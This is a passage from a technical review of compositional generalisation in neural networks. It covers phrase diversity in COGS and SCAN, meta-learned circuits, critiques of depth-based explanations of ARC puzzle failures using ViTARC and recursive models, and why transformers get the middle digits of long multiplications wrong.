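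Moisio and colleagues doubted that the last improvement came from word order, and tested this by removing the new phrases from objects while leaving them in subjects. If order and numbering were responsible, the removal should have made no difference. Accuracy fell from 32.0%, in their repetition of the experiment, to 0.2%. They argue that a network has to learn that "a cat", "a cat on a mat" and "a man painting a spaceship" are the same type of phrase, and that a phrase of this type can fill any noun's place. Only phrases that appear as both subjects and objects are evidence for this.

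They call the number of ways to build a given type of phrase its type diversity. In variants of SCAN, COGS and a third dataset, higher diversity went with better generalisation, equally for new words and new structures. More data alone did not have this effect. When they enlarged the COGS training set by 60% with familiar structures and different words, accuracy on modified subjects went from 2.1% to 1.7%. On this account, the networks failed because the training data did little to favour learning the general rule, and the failure on "jump" in SCAN had the same cause.

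### Inside a network that partly generalises

A network may answer correctly on a new structure without using a general rule. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small transformers either to translate English into Japanese or to produce logical forms. In training, modified nouns occurred only as direct objects ("gave the pen on the table to Liam"). In the test, they occurred as indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or as subjects.

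The translating network scored 99.9% on ordinary sentences, 47.0% on indirect objects and 0.0% on subjects. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork, a subset of the trained weights that does better with the rest switched off. They found one that scored 91.4% on indirect objects and another that scored 57.0% on subjects. On logical forms, the subnetwork for indirect objects scored about as well, but the one for subjects reached 12.4%.

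The subnetwork results should be read cautiously because Kumon and Yanaka chose which weights to keep by training on some of the held-out sentences, which contain the structures being tested. They argue that a procedure that only switches weights on or off can learn little of the task by itself, but 50% to 70% of the weights remained in use, so there were many possible subnetworks to choose from.

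Their second experiment tested what the subnetworks relied on. When they erased the information about where phrases begin and end from the internal states, accuracy on indirect objects fell almost to zero. When they erased only the information about modified indirect objects, which any general rule would need for these sentences, accuracy fell much less. Some of the correct answers must therefore have come from a shortcut that did not use this information. The shortcut appeared early in training, while the part of the solution that used sentence structure improved slowly over hundreds of passes through the data. This may be one reason longer training helped so much on COGS.

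More varied training examples changed how the model solved the task. Kumon and Yanaka put relative clauses on both direct and indirect objects in the training data, and accuracy on indirect objects with the original kind of modifier improved by about 40%. The extra correct answers depended on the relevant structure, as expected from Moisio and colleagues' account of diversity.

### Training on many small languages

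Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, varied the whole miniature language rather than just the phrases, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Each training episode supplies a few worked examples and a new question. Word meanings change between episodes, so memorising them is useless, and the network must learn to work out meanings from the examples and combine them.

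*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that a network trained in this way scored above 99% on the lexical gaps in COGS and 0% on the structural ones. Networks in 2020 had also failed on the structural gaps, but had done worse on the lexical ones. In a different setting, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a meta-trained network that handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

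Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, worked out how such a network finds its answers. They trained a transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers on 10,000 episodes, and it answered 94% of 2,000 new episodes correctly. In one episode, B means blue, D means pink, A means red, and the examples include "B S D = pink blue pink". The question is "A S B".

The network solves this in three steps. It first replaces the colours in the example with positions. Pink goes with the third symbol and blue with the first, so the function S stands for the order "third, first, third". It then assigns the new colours to those positions, red to the first and blue to the third. Finally, it fills the stored order with the new colours, giving blue, red, blue. Particular attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between positions, carry out each step. When Tang and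 colleagues edited the information in these heads, the output changed as they predicted.

The circuit represents only where each output comes from, not what S means. It can therefore apply a function to symbols it has not seen with that function, which is the kind of recombination that Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted networks would have reason to learn. However, every function in the task takes two symbols and rearranges or repeats them, and the outputs are two to five colours long. A stored list of positions would not be enough for a sentence nested more deeply than any example.

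### Does scale close the gap?

If variety matters, larger datasets might help simply because they tend to be more varied. Results on images and grids suggest that size without variety does little. *COGITAO* (2025) tested transformers on new combinations of known grid transformations, and ten times as much training data, up to a million examples, did not close the gap. It concludes that the architecture cannot generalise compositionally, which is a strong inference from an experiment on the amount of data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that accuracy on images fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations when there were few different concepts, but improved with more concepts in a dataset of the same size. It also proves that, if a network represents concepts as separate parts that add together, two combinations per concept value are enough for perfect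 generalisation.

Large pretrained language models do well on COGS itself. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) found that such models had no trouble with modified subjects. But ordinary text contains many sentences like "The cake on the table burned", so the structure is not new to these models, which is why Kumon and Yanaka trained their networks from scratch.

A cleaner test is to remove a construction from a language model's training text and check whether the model can still handle it. Moisio and colleagues report that Misra and Mahowald did this in 2024 with the pattern in "a beautiful five days". Related phrases left in the text, such as "the beautiful five days", helped the models generalise to the missing pattern. Moisio and colleagues count this as type diversity in principle, but think the close resemblance between the two patterns probably mattered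 more.

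## Filling in coloured grids: the ARC puzzles

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids, followed by a new "before" grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing "after" grid. François Chollet, who published the collection in 2019, meant it to test how efficiently people and machines pick up unfamiliar rules. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if its size and every cell are right.

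*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes an easy puzzle. Each red cell gets yellow cells at its four corners, each blue cell gets orange cells on its four sides, and cyan and magenta cells stay as they are. If a nine-by-nine grid contains one red and one blue cell, the rule changes eight of its 81 cells. A network that copied the input would get 90% of the cells right without learning anything about the rule.

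Each puzzle usually comes with two to five examples, which is far too few to train a network from scratch. In 2024 Michael Hodel wrote a program for each of the 400 public training puzzles that generates any number of new examples, and called the set re-arc. Researchers can now train a network on thousands of grids that follow one rule and test it on new grids that follow the same one. This is much easier than the original challenge, and if the network fails, the cause cannot be that the rule was unfamiliar.

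### Ingram and Merritt's experiment

Ingram and Merritt first trained one transformer of 1.7 million parameters on all the re-arc puzzles together. The share of whole grids it got right peaked at 3.25% after 23 passes through the data, while the share of cells it got right kept rising until pass 36, when it reached 81.80%. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the pass-36 network for each puzzle on 400 examples. Of the 400 fine-tuning runs, 302 finished.

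On 210 of those 302 puzzles (69.5%), the fine-tuned network got more than 80% of cells right but fewer than 10% of whole grids. Ingram and Merritt call this the compositional gap. It did not depend much on their choice of thresholds: 56.3% of the puzzles qualified with stricter limits of 85% and 5%, and 73.2% with looser ones of 75% and 15%. But copying would score above 85% of cells on the puzzle with the red and blue cells, so passing any of these cell thresholds does not show that a network learned part of a rule.

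Ingram and Merritt think the cause is the transformer's fixed depth, which limits how many steps it can carry out in one pass. Some puzzles seem to need more steps, for example when the solver has to keep changing the grid until nothing changes any more, or try a shape in different positions until it fits. On this view, no amount of training can improve performance on such puzzles beyond a certain point. To test the idea, they sorted the 400 puzzles into nine categories and rated how well each suits a transformer. Recolouring got the highest rating, and packing, which means placing objects under constraints such as not overlapping, got the lowest.

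Some of their results fit the ratings. After fine-tuning, the network still got no whole grids right on nine of 21 packing puzzles, while it got 99.8% right on one recolouring puzzle. Their main example, which they call a "smoking gun", is puzzle 694f12f3, where the network got 99.33% of cells right but levelled off at 17.75% of whole grids. They conclude that it had learned the local rules but could not carry out the search that the whole grid required.

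The fine-tuning was a weak test of what a transformer can learn, though. Ingram and Merritt used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices. These matrices had about 50,000 weights and were only in the feed-forward layers, so the attention steps, which move information between cells, did not change. Ingram and Merritt argue that 400 examples per puzzle rule out a shortage of data, but they did not try more examples or more layers.

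### What the main example can show

If errors in different cells were independent, they would produce the main example's two scores on grids of about 257 cells. The example is therefore evidence of a special difficulty with getting whole grids right only if the grids were smaller than that. Ingram and Merritt do not say how large the grids were or whether the padding around small grids counted towards the cell score. They also do not report an independence baseline or a copy baseline.

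The two percentages set a lower limit on the average grid size. The network failed on 82.25% of the grids, and each failure needs at least one wrong cell. If only 0.67% of cells were wrong, the grids must have averaged at least 123 cells, or slightly more than 11 by 11. If the average was between 123 and 257 cells, the network got fewer grids fully right than it would have if its errors were independent. Above 257, it got more. If the score covered the full 30-by-30 canvas, independent errors would have left only 0.24% of grids fully right, and 17.75% would be a very good result.

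On puzzle dae9d2b5, the network also got 99.33% of the cells right but no complete grid, so the cell score alone is a poor guide to whether whole grids are correct. The two puzzles may have had grids of different sizes, or the errors may have been spread differently across the grids, perhaps because the network always missed the few cells that the rule changes. We can't tell which explanation is right without a copy baseline.

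There are signs that copying matters here. Ingram and Merritt pre-trained their original network with software they later rebuilt after finding flaws, one of which they name "Identity-Copy Bias". They also tested a network without fine-tuning on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original collection. Whole-grid accuracy fell from 2.34% on re-arc to 0.34%, while cell accuracy rose from 71.6% to 89.37%. They take the rise to mean that the network's knowledge of local patterns carried over to new puzzles. It would be odd for a network to understand harder, unfamiliar puzzles better than the ones it had trained on, so a simpler explanation is that the ARC-AGI-2 answers have more background or resemble their inputs more. Thoms and colleagues had already found that black background cells accounted for much of their solver's cell accuracy.

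The ARC-AGI-2 test provides little evidence for Ingram and Merritt's ratings, because the network failed on 118 of the 120 puzzles. The categories they had rated as a poor fit for transformers accounted for 68.6% of the failures, but they contained 82 of the 120 puzzles, or 68.3%, so failures were about as common there as elsewhere. The category labels were also unreliable, since they came from a classifier that was right on 36% of puzzles overall, although it did far better on the largest category.

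### A case where errors must cluster

Ingram and Merritt cite a second network as outside support. Paul Fletcher-Hill's 2024 project Mini-ARC trained a transformer with 67 million parameters only on ARC data, and on a restricted set of puzzles it got 95.3% of cells and 41.2% of grids right. (The name is confusing, because Kim, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, in *Playgrounds for Abstraction and Reasoning*, use it for a separate dataset of five-by-five puzzles.)

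If errors were independent, Fletcher-Hill's per-cell and whole-grid accuracies would match only for grids of about 18 cells. On ten-by-ten grids, independent errors would leave 0.8% of grids fully right, about a fiftieth of the actual figure. So unless the grids were tiny, the errors must have clustered, with many grids completely right and several mistakes in each of the others. A failed grid had about 8% of its cells wrong on average.

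We would expect this clustering if the network found the rule for some puzzles and missed it for others. It is hard to reconcile with a general inability to assemble correct cells into a whole, since the network did assemble them in two cases out of five. The result therefore supports Ingram and Merritt's claim less than they suggest, despite the large gap between the percentages.

### The same puzzles with more training

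The best check on the ceiling comes from *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They trained a separate three-layer network from scratch for each of the 400 re-arc puzzles, using a million generated examples per puzzle. They counted a grid as solved only if everything matched, including the padding.

Their first version adapted a standard vision transformer, which normally cuts an image into patches, to treat each cell as its own token. It solved 18% of test grids. Many of its wrong answers were the wrong size. In one, the network wrote 19 cells instead of 20, which shifts every later cell out of place when the sequence is folded back into a grid.

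Li and colleagues traced this to how they had padded the grids. They had flattened each grid into a sequence and put the padding at the end, so the same position in the sequence could belong to different rows in different grids. They switched to padding the grid in two dimensions before flattening it, so that each position always meant the same row and column. But the network then continued past the edge of the answer and filled the whole canvas. When Li and colleagues cropped one such output to the right size, every remaining cell was correct. The network had solved the puzzle but failed to stop in the right place, much like the networks on SCAN's longer commands.

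They then added tokens that mark the ends of rows and the edges of the grid, and encoded each cell's row and column. The share of test grids solved rose to 66%. A final version, ViTARC, reached 75% after three more changes. It learned how much weight to give to position, biased attention according to the distance between cells, and received information from a standard image-processing tool about which object each cell belonged to. On more than half of the 400 puzzles, ViTARC solved at least 95% of the test grids.

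The network had three layers throughout, so the rise from 18% to 75% came from changes in how it represents a grid, and most of the first version's failures were not due to depth. Results for the puzzles that Ingram and Merritt single out support the same conclusion. The table lists their main example and the ten puzzles they present as the most extreme cases.

| Puzzle | Cells right, Ingram and Merritt | Whole grids right, Ingram and Merritt | Whole grids right, Li and colleagues |
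|---|---|---|---|
| 694f12f3 (main example) | 99.33% | 17.75% | 94% |
| 63613498 | 99.36% | 0.00% | 16% |
| dae9d2b5 | 99.33% | 0.00% | 97% |
| a8d7556c | 98.84% | 0.00% | 100% |
| ed36ccf7 | 98.78% | 0.22% | 100% |
| 447fd412 | 98.66% | 0.00% | 3% |
| c8cbb738 | 98.47% | 0.50% | 0% |
| a699fb00 | 98.44% | 0.00% | 100% |
| ce22a75a | 98.41% | 0.00% | 100% |
| d9f24cd1 | 98.22% | 0.00% | 74% |
| 623ea044 | 98.22% | 0.00% | 4% |

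A three-layer transformer solved the main example 94% of the time, so the plateau at 17.75% was not a limit of the architecture. Five of the ten extreme puzzles were also almost completely solvable. On four others, ViTARC solved 16% of grids or fewer even with a million examples, so these may still reflect a real limit of some kind.

### How much training the puzzles need

Li and colleagues tested how many of their million examples they needed. On ten puzzles, the average share of grids solved was practically zero with up to 100,000 examples, 0.5% with 500,000 and 73% with a million. They attribute the threshold to the size of their network, which has about 2.8 million parameters.

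However, each network saw its training data only once, so a network with fewer examples also trained for fewer steps, about 125 for 1,000 examples and 125,000 for a million. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of fewer examples from the effect of fewer training steps. The jump between 500,000 and a million examples may mean only that the network needed a certain number of steps before it could produce perfect grids.

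Costa, Freire and Oliveira (2025) show in *The role of positional encodings in the ARC benchmark* that a million examples are not always necessary. They trained transformers on ten re-arc puzzles, with 100,000 examples of each and repeated passes through the data. A network that encoded both row and column got around 90% of whole grids right. Their grids were smaller than many of Li and colleagues', since a grid's height and width could total at most 40.

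ViTARC solved only 6% and 19% of grids on two of the puzzles that Costa and colleagues list. Even with perfect scores on the other eight, an average of 90% over ten puzzles requires an average of at least 50% on these two. The smaller grids may account for much of the difference, but a low ViTARC score clearly does not mean that a puzzle is hard in every setting.

Costa and colleagues also varied the number of layers. A one-layer network that encoded rows and columns was competitive with larger networks of up to six layers that encoded only position in the sequence. If having too few layers were the main obstacle, the six-layer networks should have had a clear advantage.

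Costa and colleagues tested the effect of position with a puzzle that asks the solver to join two cells of the same colour at opposite ends of a row. They generated examples, rotated them by 90 degrees so that the lines ran down columns, and trained one copy of the language model CodeT5+ on each version. The model did much better on rows, although the two versions are equally hard for a person and need the same number of steps. CodeT5+ favours tokens that are close together in the sequence, where neighbouring cells in a column are a whole row apart. When the researchers changed the encoding to favour the relevant cells, the scores on columns improved considerably.

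### What the difficulty ratings predict

Ingram and Merritt compared their ratings with ViTARC's scores across the 400 puzzles. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.10, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.045), and the ratings account for about 1% of the variation in the rankings.

The results for graph-like puzzles are more damaging, because these puzzles involve tracing paths or relations between objects, and a network of fixed depth should do much worse on them. ViTARC solved 75.8% of their test grids, against 77.6% for puzzles about simpler spatial patterns and 77.7% for recolouring. Ingram and Merritt respond that a network trained on a million examples can memorise what a network with less data has to compose. But the number of possible grids is enormous, and the test grids were new, so memorising examples could not have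 been enough. Ingram and Merritt also say their ratings are meant mainly for networks with little data, which is a retreat from the claim that more data could not raise the ceiling.

The lowest-rated puzzles did score lower, averaging 51.9%, and this is the best evidence for a ceiling. But results on the 28 packing puzzles varied widely. ViTARC solved more than 90% of the test grids on ten of them and fewer than 25% on 13, so three layers are evidently enough for some packing puzzles.

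One reason for the spread may be that the labels came from the code that generates each puzzle. A loop that keeps placing shapes until they fit may show how the program builds an example rather than what a solver has to do. Ingram and Merritt designed their sorting rules to separate the two, but they concede that a network may solve a puzzle by a simpler route than its label suggests. The labels are also inconsistent. Ingram and Merritt describe their main example as packing in the text, but their full list of puzzles puts it under topology, the category for connections and neighbours. Six of the ten puzzles in their table of extremes also have a different category in the full list.

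Ingram and Merritt rely most on 137eaa0f, a packing puzzle on which ViTARC solved no grids. ViTARC's score also rounds to zero on five other puzzles. Two of these are recolouring puzzles, the type Ingram and Merritt rated the best fit for transformers. On another of the five, the plain vision transformer with the same three layers solved 26% of grids. On puzzle 995c5fa3, the plain network solved every grid, the version with row and column markers solved none, and the final version solved them all. Because scores can vary this much between versions and each network was trained only once, a score of zero is weak evidence about what an architecture can do.

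Fixed depth may still be why ViTARC cannot solve some puzzles. The theory that fixed depth limits a model is sound for tasks whose number of steps grows with the input, and the path-finding experiments test it directly. Showing that fixed depth matters on grids would require varying the number of layers or comparing grids that follow the same rule but need different numbers of steps, and Ingram and Merritt did neither.

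Depth also cannot explain failures on rules that take a single step. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, built ARC-like images with one object on a canvas and an instruction to transform it. In one set, the instruction was to move the object six cells left or six cells up. Two shapes, two colours and two instructions make eight combinations, and the networks saw four of them in training. A transformer with 4.6 million parameters failed to generalise to the other four, as did the other standard networks they tried. New combinations take no more steps than old ones, so the combinations missing from training are the more likely cause.

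They scored whole images because an average over pixels can hide the errors that matter. They also built their own network, which was nearly perfect on the new combinations in one of two sets of images. Its internal features showed that this came from a bias they had designed into it for that task, not from reusable representations of shape, colour and movement.

### Networks that revise the whole grid

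If a single pass allows too few steps, a network can use the same layers many times. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, do this. Each keeps a draft of the whole answer and working notes, which are lists of numbers attached to the cells. It passes the puzzle, the draft and the notes through its layers, updates the notes and the draft, then repeats with the updated versions. Training scores the draft after each of several rounds, so the network learns to improve an imperfect grid. HRM divides the work between two small networks, one of which updates more often than the other, and TRM uses one.

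Repetition could help in two ways. It gives the network more steps than it has layers, which would address the problem if the fixed-depth explanation is right. It also lets the network revise a cell based on the rest of its draft, so it can remove contradictions that would remain if it predicted all cells at once.

In *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles*, the models had two attempts at each ARC puzzle. TRM solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1, the original collection, and HRM solved 40.3%. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM solved 7.8% and HRM 5.0%. The gap was wider on hard Sudoku puzzles, where TRM solved 87.4% and HRM 55%, and on mazes, where TRM solved 85.3% and HRM 74.5%. Three large language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

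Ingram and Merritt think these networks do well because repetition supplies the iteration that ordinary transformers lack, though they left testing this to future work. The ARC scores can be explained without that iteration. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post by mvakde, describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison covers only systems that, like mvakde's, keep training on each new puzzle's examples before answering. This extra training may account for much of HRM's and TRM's ARC scores, because it helps a network find the rule, whereas more passes help it apply a rule it has found.

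*ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) reports a score of 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 for another network trained from scratch, well above both recursive models. The gain came from treating the puzzles as images. Results on ARC therefore do not show that recursion is necessary, but it may still explain the scores on Sudoku, where each entry restricts many others and a solver benefits from going back over its work.

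Ingram and Merritt predict that a transformer with learned repetition will gain more than 20 percentage points on iterative puzzles, and say that a gain of less than ten would count against their view. ARC is poorly suited to testing this because only five of the 400 puzzles are iterative. ViTARC, which has no learned repetition, already solved 82% and 84% of the grids on two of those five.

### Finding the rule and drawing the grid

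Language models can put a rule into words, so we can check whether a wrong grid comes from a wrong rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC in which each puzzle is based on one idea, such as "inside and outside". The models had to state the rule and produce the output grid. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

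When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, they found the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. OpenAI's o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of puzzles and drew 29.2% of the grids correctly, compared with 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models had trouble even with the size of the grid, and o3 did much better when it could run image-processing code. This is the closest example in the ARC literature of a system that finds the rule but cannot produce the whole grid, although much of the trouble seems to lie in seeing the grid accurately.

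Models given the puzzles as tables of numbers had the opposite problem, sometimes producing the correct grid but stating the wrong rule. With a medium reasoning budget, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% for people working from pictures. When o3 could also run code, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The share for people was about 7%, although Beger and colleagues could not classify roughly a fifth of people's rules.

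In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, and the resulting grid was wrong. A fully correct grid is therefore better evidence that a model has the rule than a high cell score is, but it is not conclusive either.

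### ARC scores since 2024

Scores on the original task, in which every test puzzle has a new rule, rose quickly once researchers let models do more computation on each puzzle. The winning program in the 2024 ARC Prize competition solved about 54% of a private test set. It used a language model that continued training on each puzzle's examples. Soon after, an early version of o3, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, solved 76% of a different set on a low setting and 88% on a high one. People average about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier. According to the competition's report, as quoted by Ingram and Merritt, no system that produced its grid directly, without this extra computation, scored above 11%.

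That contrast shows that extra computation at test time helps, but it does not separate the effect of depth from other effects. A chain of thought gives a model more steps and also lets it propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. A ViTARC network is trained on a million examples of a single rule, so it does not have to search for one. This is why it can solve 75% of its grids with three layers but has no way to attempt an unseen puzzle.

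Beger and colleagues note that reasoning models have passed human performance on ARC-AGI-1, so it is no longer a useful measure of the gap between people and the best models. On ARC-AGI-2, methods from the 2024 competition scored in the low single digits when the puzzles were released in 2025. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models had reached the low double digits by the end of that year. Models have improved a great deal since, so scores in late 2026 are at least that high.

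## Multiplying long numbers

Ingram and Merritt could only estimate how many steps an ARC puzzle takes. The steps in long multiplication are easier to establish, because the schoolbook method shows exactly which input digits each output digit depends on. Researchers can also generate as many problems as they like, and every problem has one right answer.

### One multiplication, column by column

Take 4,729 × 3,586. Call the digits of the first number a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃, counting from the right, so that a₀ is 9 and a₃ is 4. Call the digits of the second number b₀ to b₃ in the same way. To get the output digit in column k, add up every product aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j = k, then add the carry from the column to the right. The last digit of this total is the output digit, and the rest of the total is the next carry:

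totalₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all i + j = k) + carryₖ₋₁

digitₖ = totalₖ mod 10

carryₖ = totalₖ ÷ 10, rounded down

| Column | Products of digits | Sum | Carry in | Total | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9×6 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 9×8 + 2×6 | 84 | 5 | 89 | 9 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 9×5 + 2×8 + 7×6 | 103 | 8 | 111 | 1 | 11 |
| Thousands | 9×3 + 2×5 + 7×8 + 4×6 | 117 | 11 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
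| Ten thousands | 2×3 + 7×5 + 4×8 | 73 | 12 | 85 | 5 | 8 |
| Hundred thousands | 7×3 + 4×5 | 41 | 8 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Millions | 4×3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 16,958,194. Its last digit depends only on 9 × 6. The first digit is also easy to predict, because a four-digit number starting with 4 multiplied by one starting with 3 is at least 12 million and less than 20 million, so the answer must start with 1. The leading digits of the two factors don't always determine the first digit of the answer, but they usually leave only a few options.

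The thousands digit is much harder. It depends on the four products in its own column and on a carry of 11, which depends on the six products to the right. An error of 1 in the total gives the wrong digit. Changing one input digit can also change several digits of the answer. If the 2 in 4,729 becomes a 3, the answer becomes 16,994,054. The first three digits and the last one stay the same, and the four in between change.

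In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern in a one-layer transformer that multiplied five-digit numbers. They also fixed some digits of the second number at zero, which controls how much the rows of a written multiplication overlap. In the table, d marks a digit that can take any value.

| Digit of the answer | Second number d000d | Second number 000dd | Second number ddddd |
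|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 98.6% | 100% | 91.3% |
| 2nd | 96.9% | 100% | 39.9% |
| 3rd | 95.2% | 100% | 13.4% |
| 4th | 85.1% | 93.8% | 10.5% |
| 5th | 40.2% | 45.2% | 9.9% |
| 6th | 28.6% | 21.6% | 9.5% |
| 7th | 96.0% | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| 8th | 96.4% | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| 9th | 99.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| 10th (units) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole answer | 16.8% | 5.2% | 0% |

The first two columns of results involve the same amount of multiplying, since the second number has two free digits in each. In d000d the two rows overlap only in the fifth and sixth places, and the network does badly only in those two. In 000dd they overlap in five places, and it does badly in all five. When every digit is free, the network gets each of the middle digits of the answer right about 10% of the time, which is what guessing would give.

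### Computation graphs and partly correct answers

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the language models of the time could carry out procedures like this one. It represented each problem as a computation graph. The graph starts from the input digits, and every later point is the result of one simple operation, such as multiplying two digits, adding, or taking a carry. Arrows show which earlier values each operation uses. For 7 × 49, the 7 and the 9 lead to 63, which leads to an output digit of 3 and a carry of 6. The 7 and the 4 lead to 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. Larger problems have graphs that are deeper, with more steps in a row, and wider, with more results to keep track of at once.

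GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. Accuracy fell almost to zero for five-digit numbers. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on examples with every step written out gave the same result, as did continuing for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

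Those tests mostly use problem sizes missing from the training data, so the failures reflect gaps in data coverage and don't show that GPT-3 couldn't assemble an answer. Another of their experiments comes closer to showing such an inability. They trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million problems of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit, and it still failed on new three-digit problems.

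Wrong answers were often partly right, and Dziri and colleagues explained which parts with a measure called relative information gain. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about an output digit Y (its entropy), and H(Y | X) the uncertainty that remains once we know some input digits X. Then

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

A value of 1 means that X completely determines Y, and 0 means that X gives no information about Y. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digits of the two inputs together have a gain of 1.000 for the last output digit. The first digits of the two inputs have a gain of 0.793 for the first output digit, but only 0.088 for the second. One of the last input digits alone has a gain of 0.223 for the last output digit. For example, if either number ends in 0, so does the product. For the four middle output digits, no single input digit or pair in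 the paper's table has a gain as high as 0.01.

The models tended to get the first and last digits right, along with the answer's length and the number of zeros at its end. Getting parts of a product right is therefore weak evidence that a model can multiply.

### Matching fragments from the training data

*Faith and Fate* mainly claims that models solve these problems by matching fragments of computation graphs they have seen before. A fragment is one result and everything that leads to it. The carry of 6 in 7 × 49 depends only on 7 × 9, so the same fragment occurs in 7 × 39. Dziri and colleagues counted how often the fragments needed for each test problem had appeared in training, grouping them by depth. The fragments behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong answers. They argue that a model that has seen most of a problem's fragments can piece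 together an answer without learning the general method.

That result is a correlation with other possible explanations. Problems made of common fragments may also be easier, for instance because they involve smaller numbers or fewer carries. A network that had learned the general rule imperfectly would also do better on patterns it had seen more often in training.

Dziri and colleagues sorted the errors in the models' written steps into local ones, where a model gets a single operation wrong although its inputs are right, and propagated ones, where the operation is right but an input is already wrong. Propagated errors were usually more common, and the share of fully correct results fell towards zero deeper in the computation graph. They concluded that the models had memorised single steps and could not combine them. But we would expect the same figures if a model occasionally made a mistake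 at any step, since the mistake would carry through to every later step.

Another result suggests that the model did not always rely on its written steps. Among its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from its training, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised the answers from its original training text. There are 810,000 problems of that size, so memorisation seems unlikely to explain all of them. The model may have worked out much of the answer separately from the steps.

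*Faith and Fate* also applies the independence baseline to the steps of a calculation to argue that errors must grow with problem size. The argument gives no lower limit on the error rate per step, which matters because later models make far fewer errors per step.

### What later models can do

Models that write out their reasoning can now multiply much longer numbers. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, whereas GPT-4o struggled with four. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the leading models of early 2026 stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four, and all the models failed at 15.

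*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test with problems of up to nine digits, reports better results. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right. The original May 2025 test reported that no model could solve the hardest problem, but a rounding error had made the answer key wrong, so the improvement on that problem may be smaller than it looks.

Progress has been slower without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit problems when they have to answer at once, but even the leading ones fail at five digits. GPT-4 solved about half of the three-digit problems in 2023, so the length that models can handle has grown by perhaps one digit in three years. Written reasoning has brought much larger gains, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through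 single-token number embeddings* (2025) found reasoning models using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

Models still make errors in roughly the same places. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists the middle digits as the hardest part of a product. It also cites a 2024 result by Gambardella and colleagues, in which language models identified the first digit of a product but failed on the last, even though the last digit takes only one entry from the multiplication table. A pretrained model therefore does not necessarily use the fact that one pair of digits determines the last digit. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on sums of up to 100 digits, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which is also the better method for multiplication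 when the product must be correct.

### A network that learned to multiply in one pass

Large language models are poorly suited to studying why the middle digits are hard, because we don't control their training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that differed only in how they were trained. Each had two layers with four attention heads, started from random weights, and trained on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers written with the units digit first.

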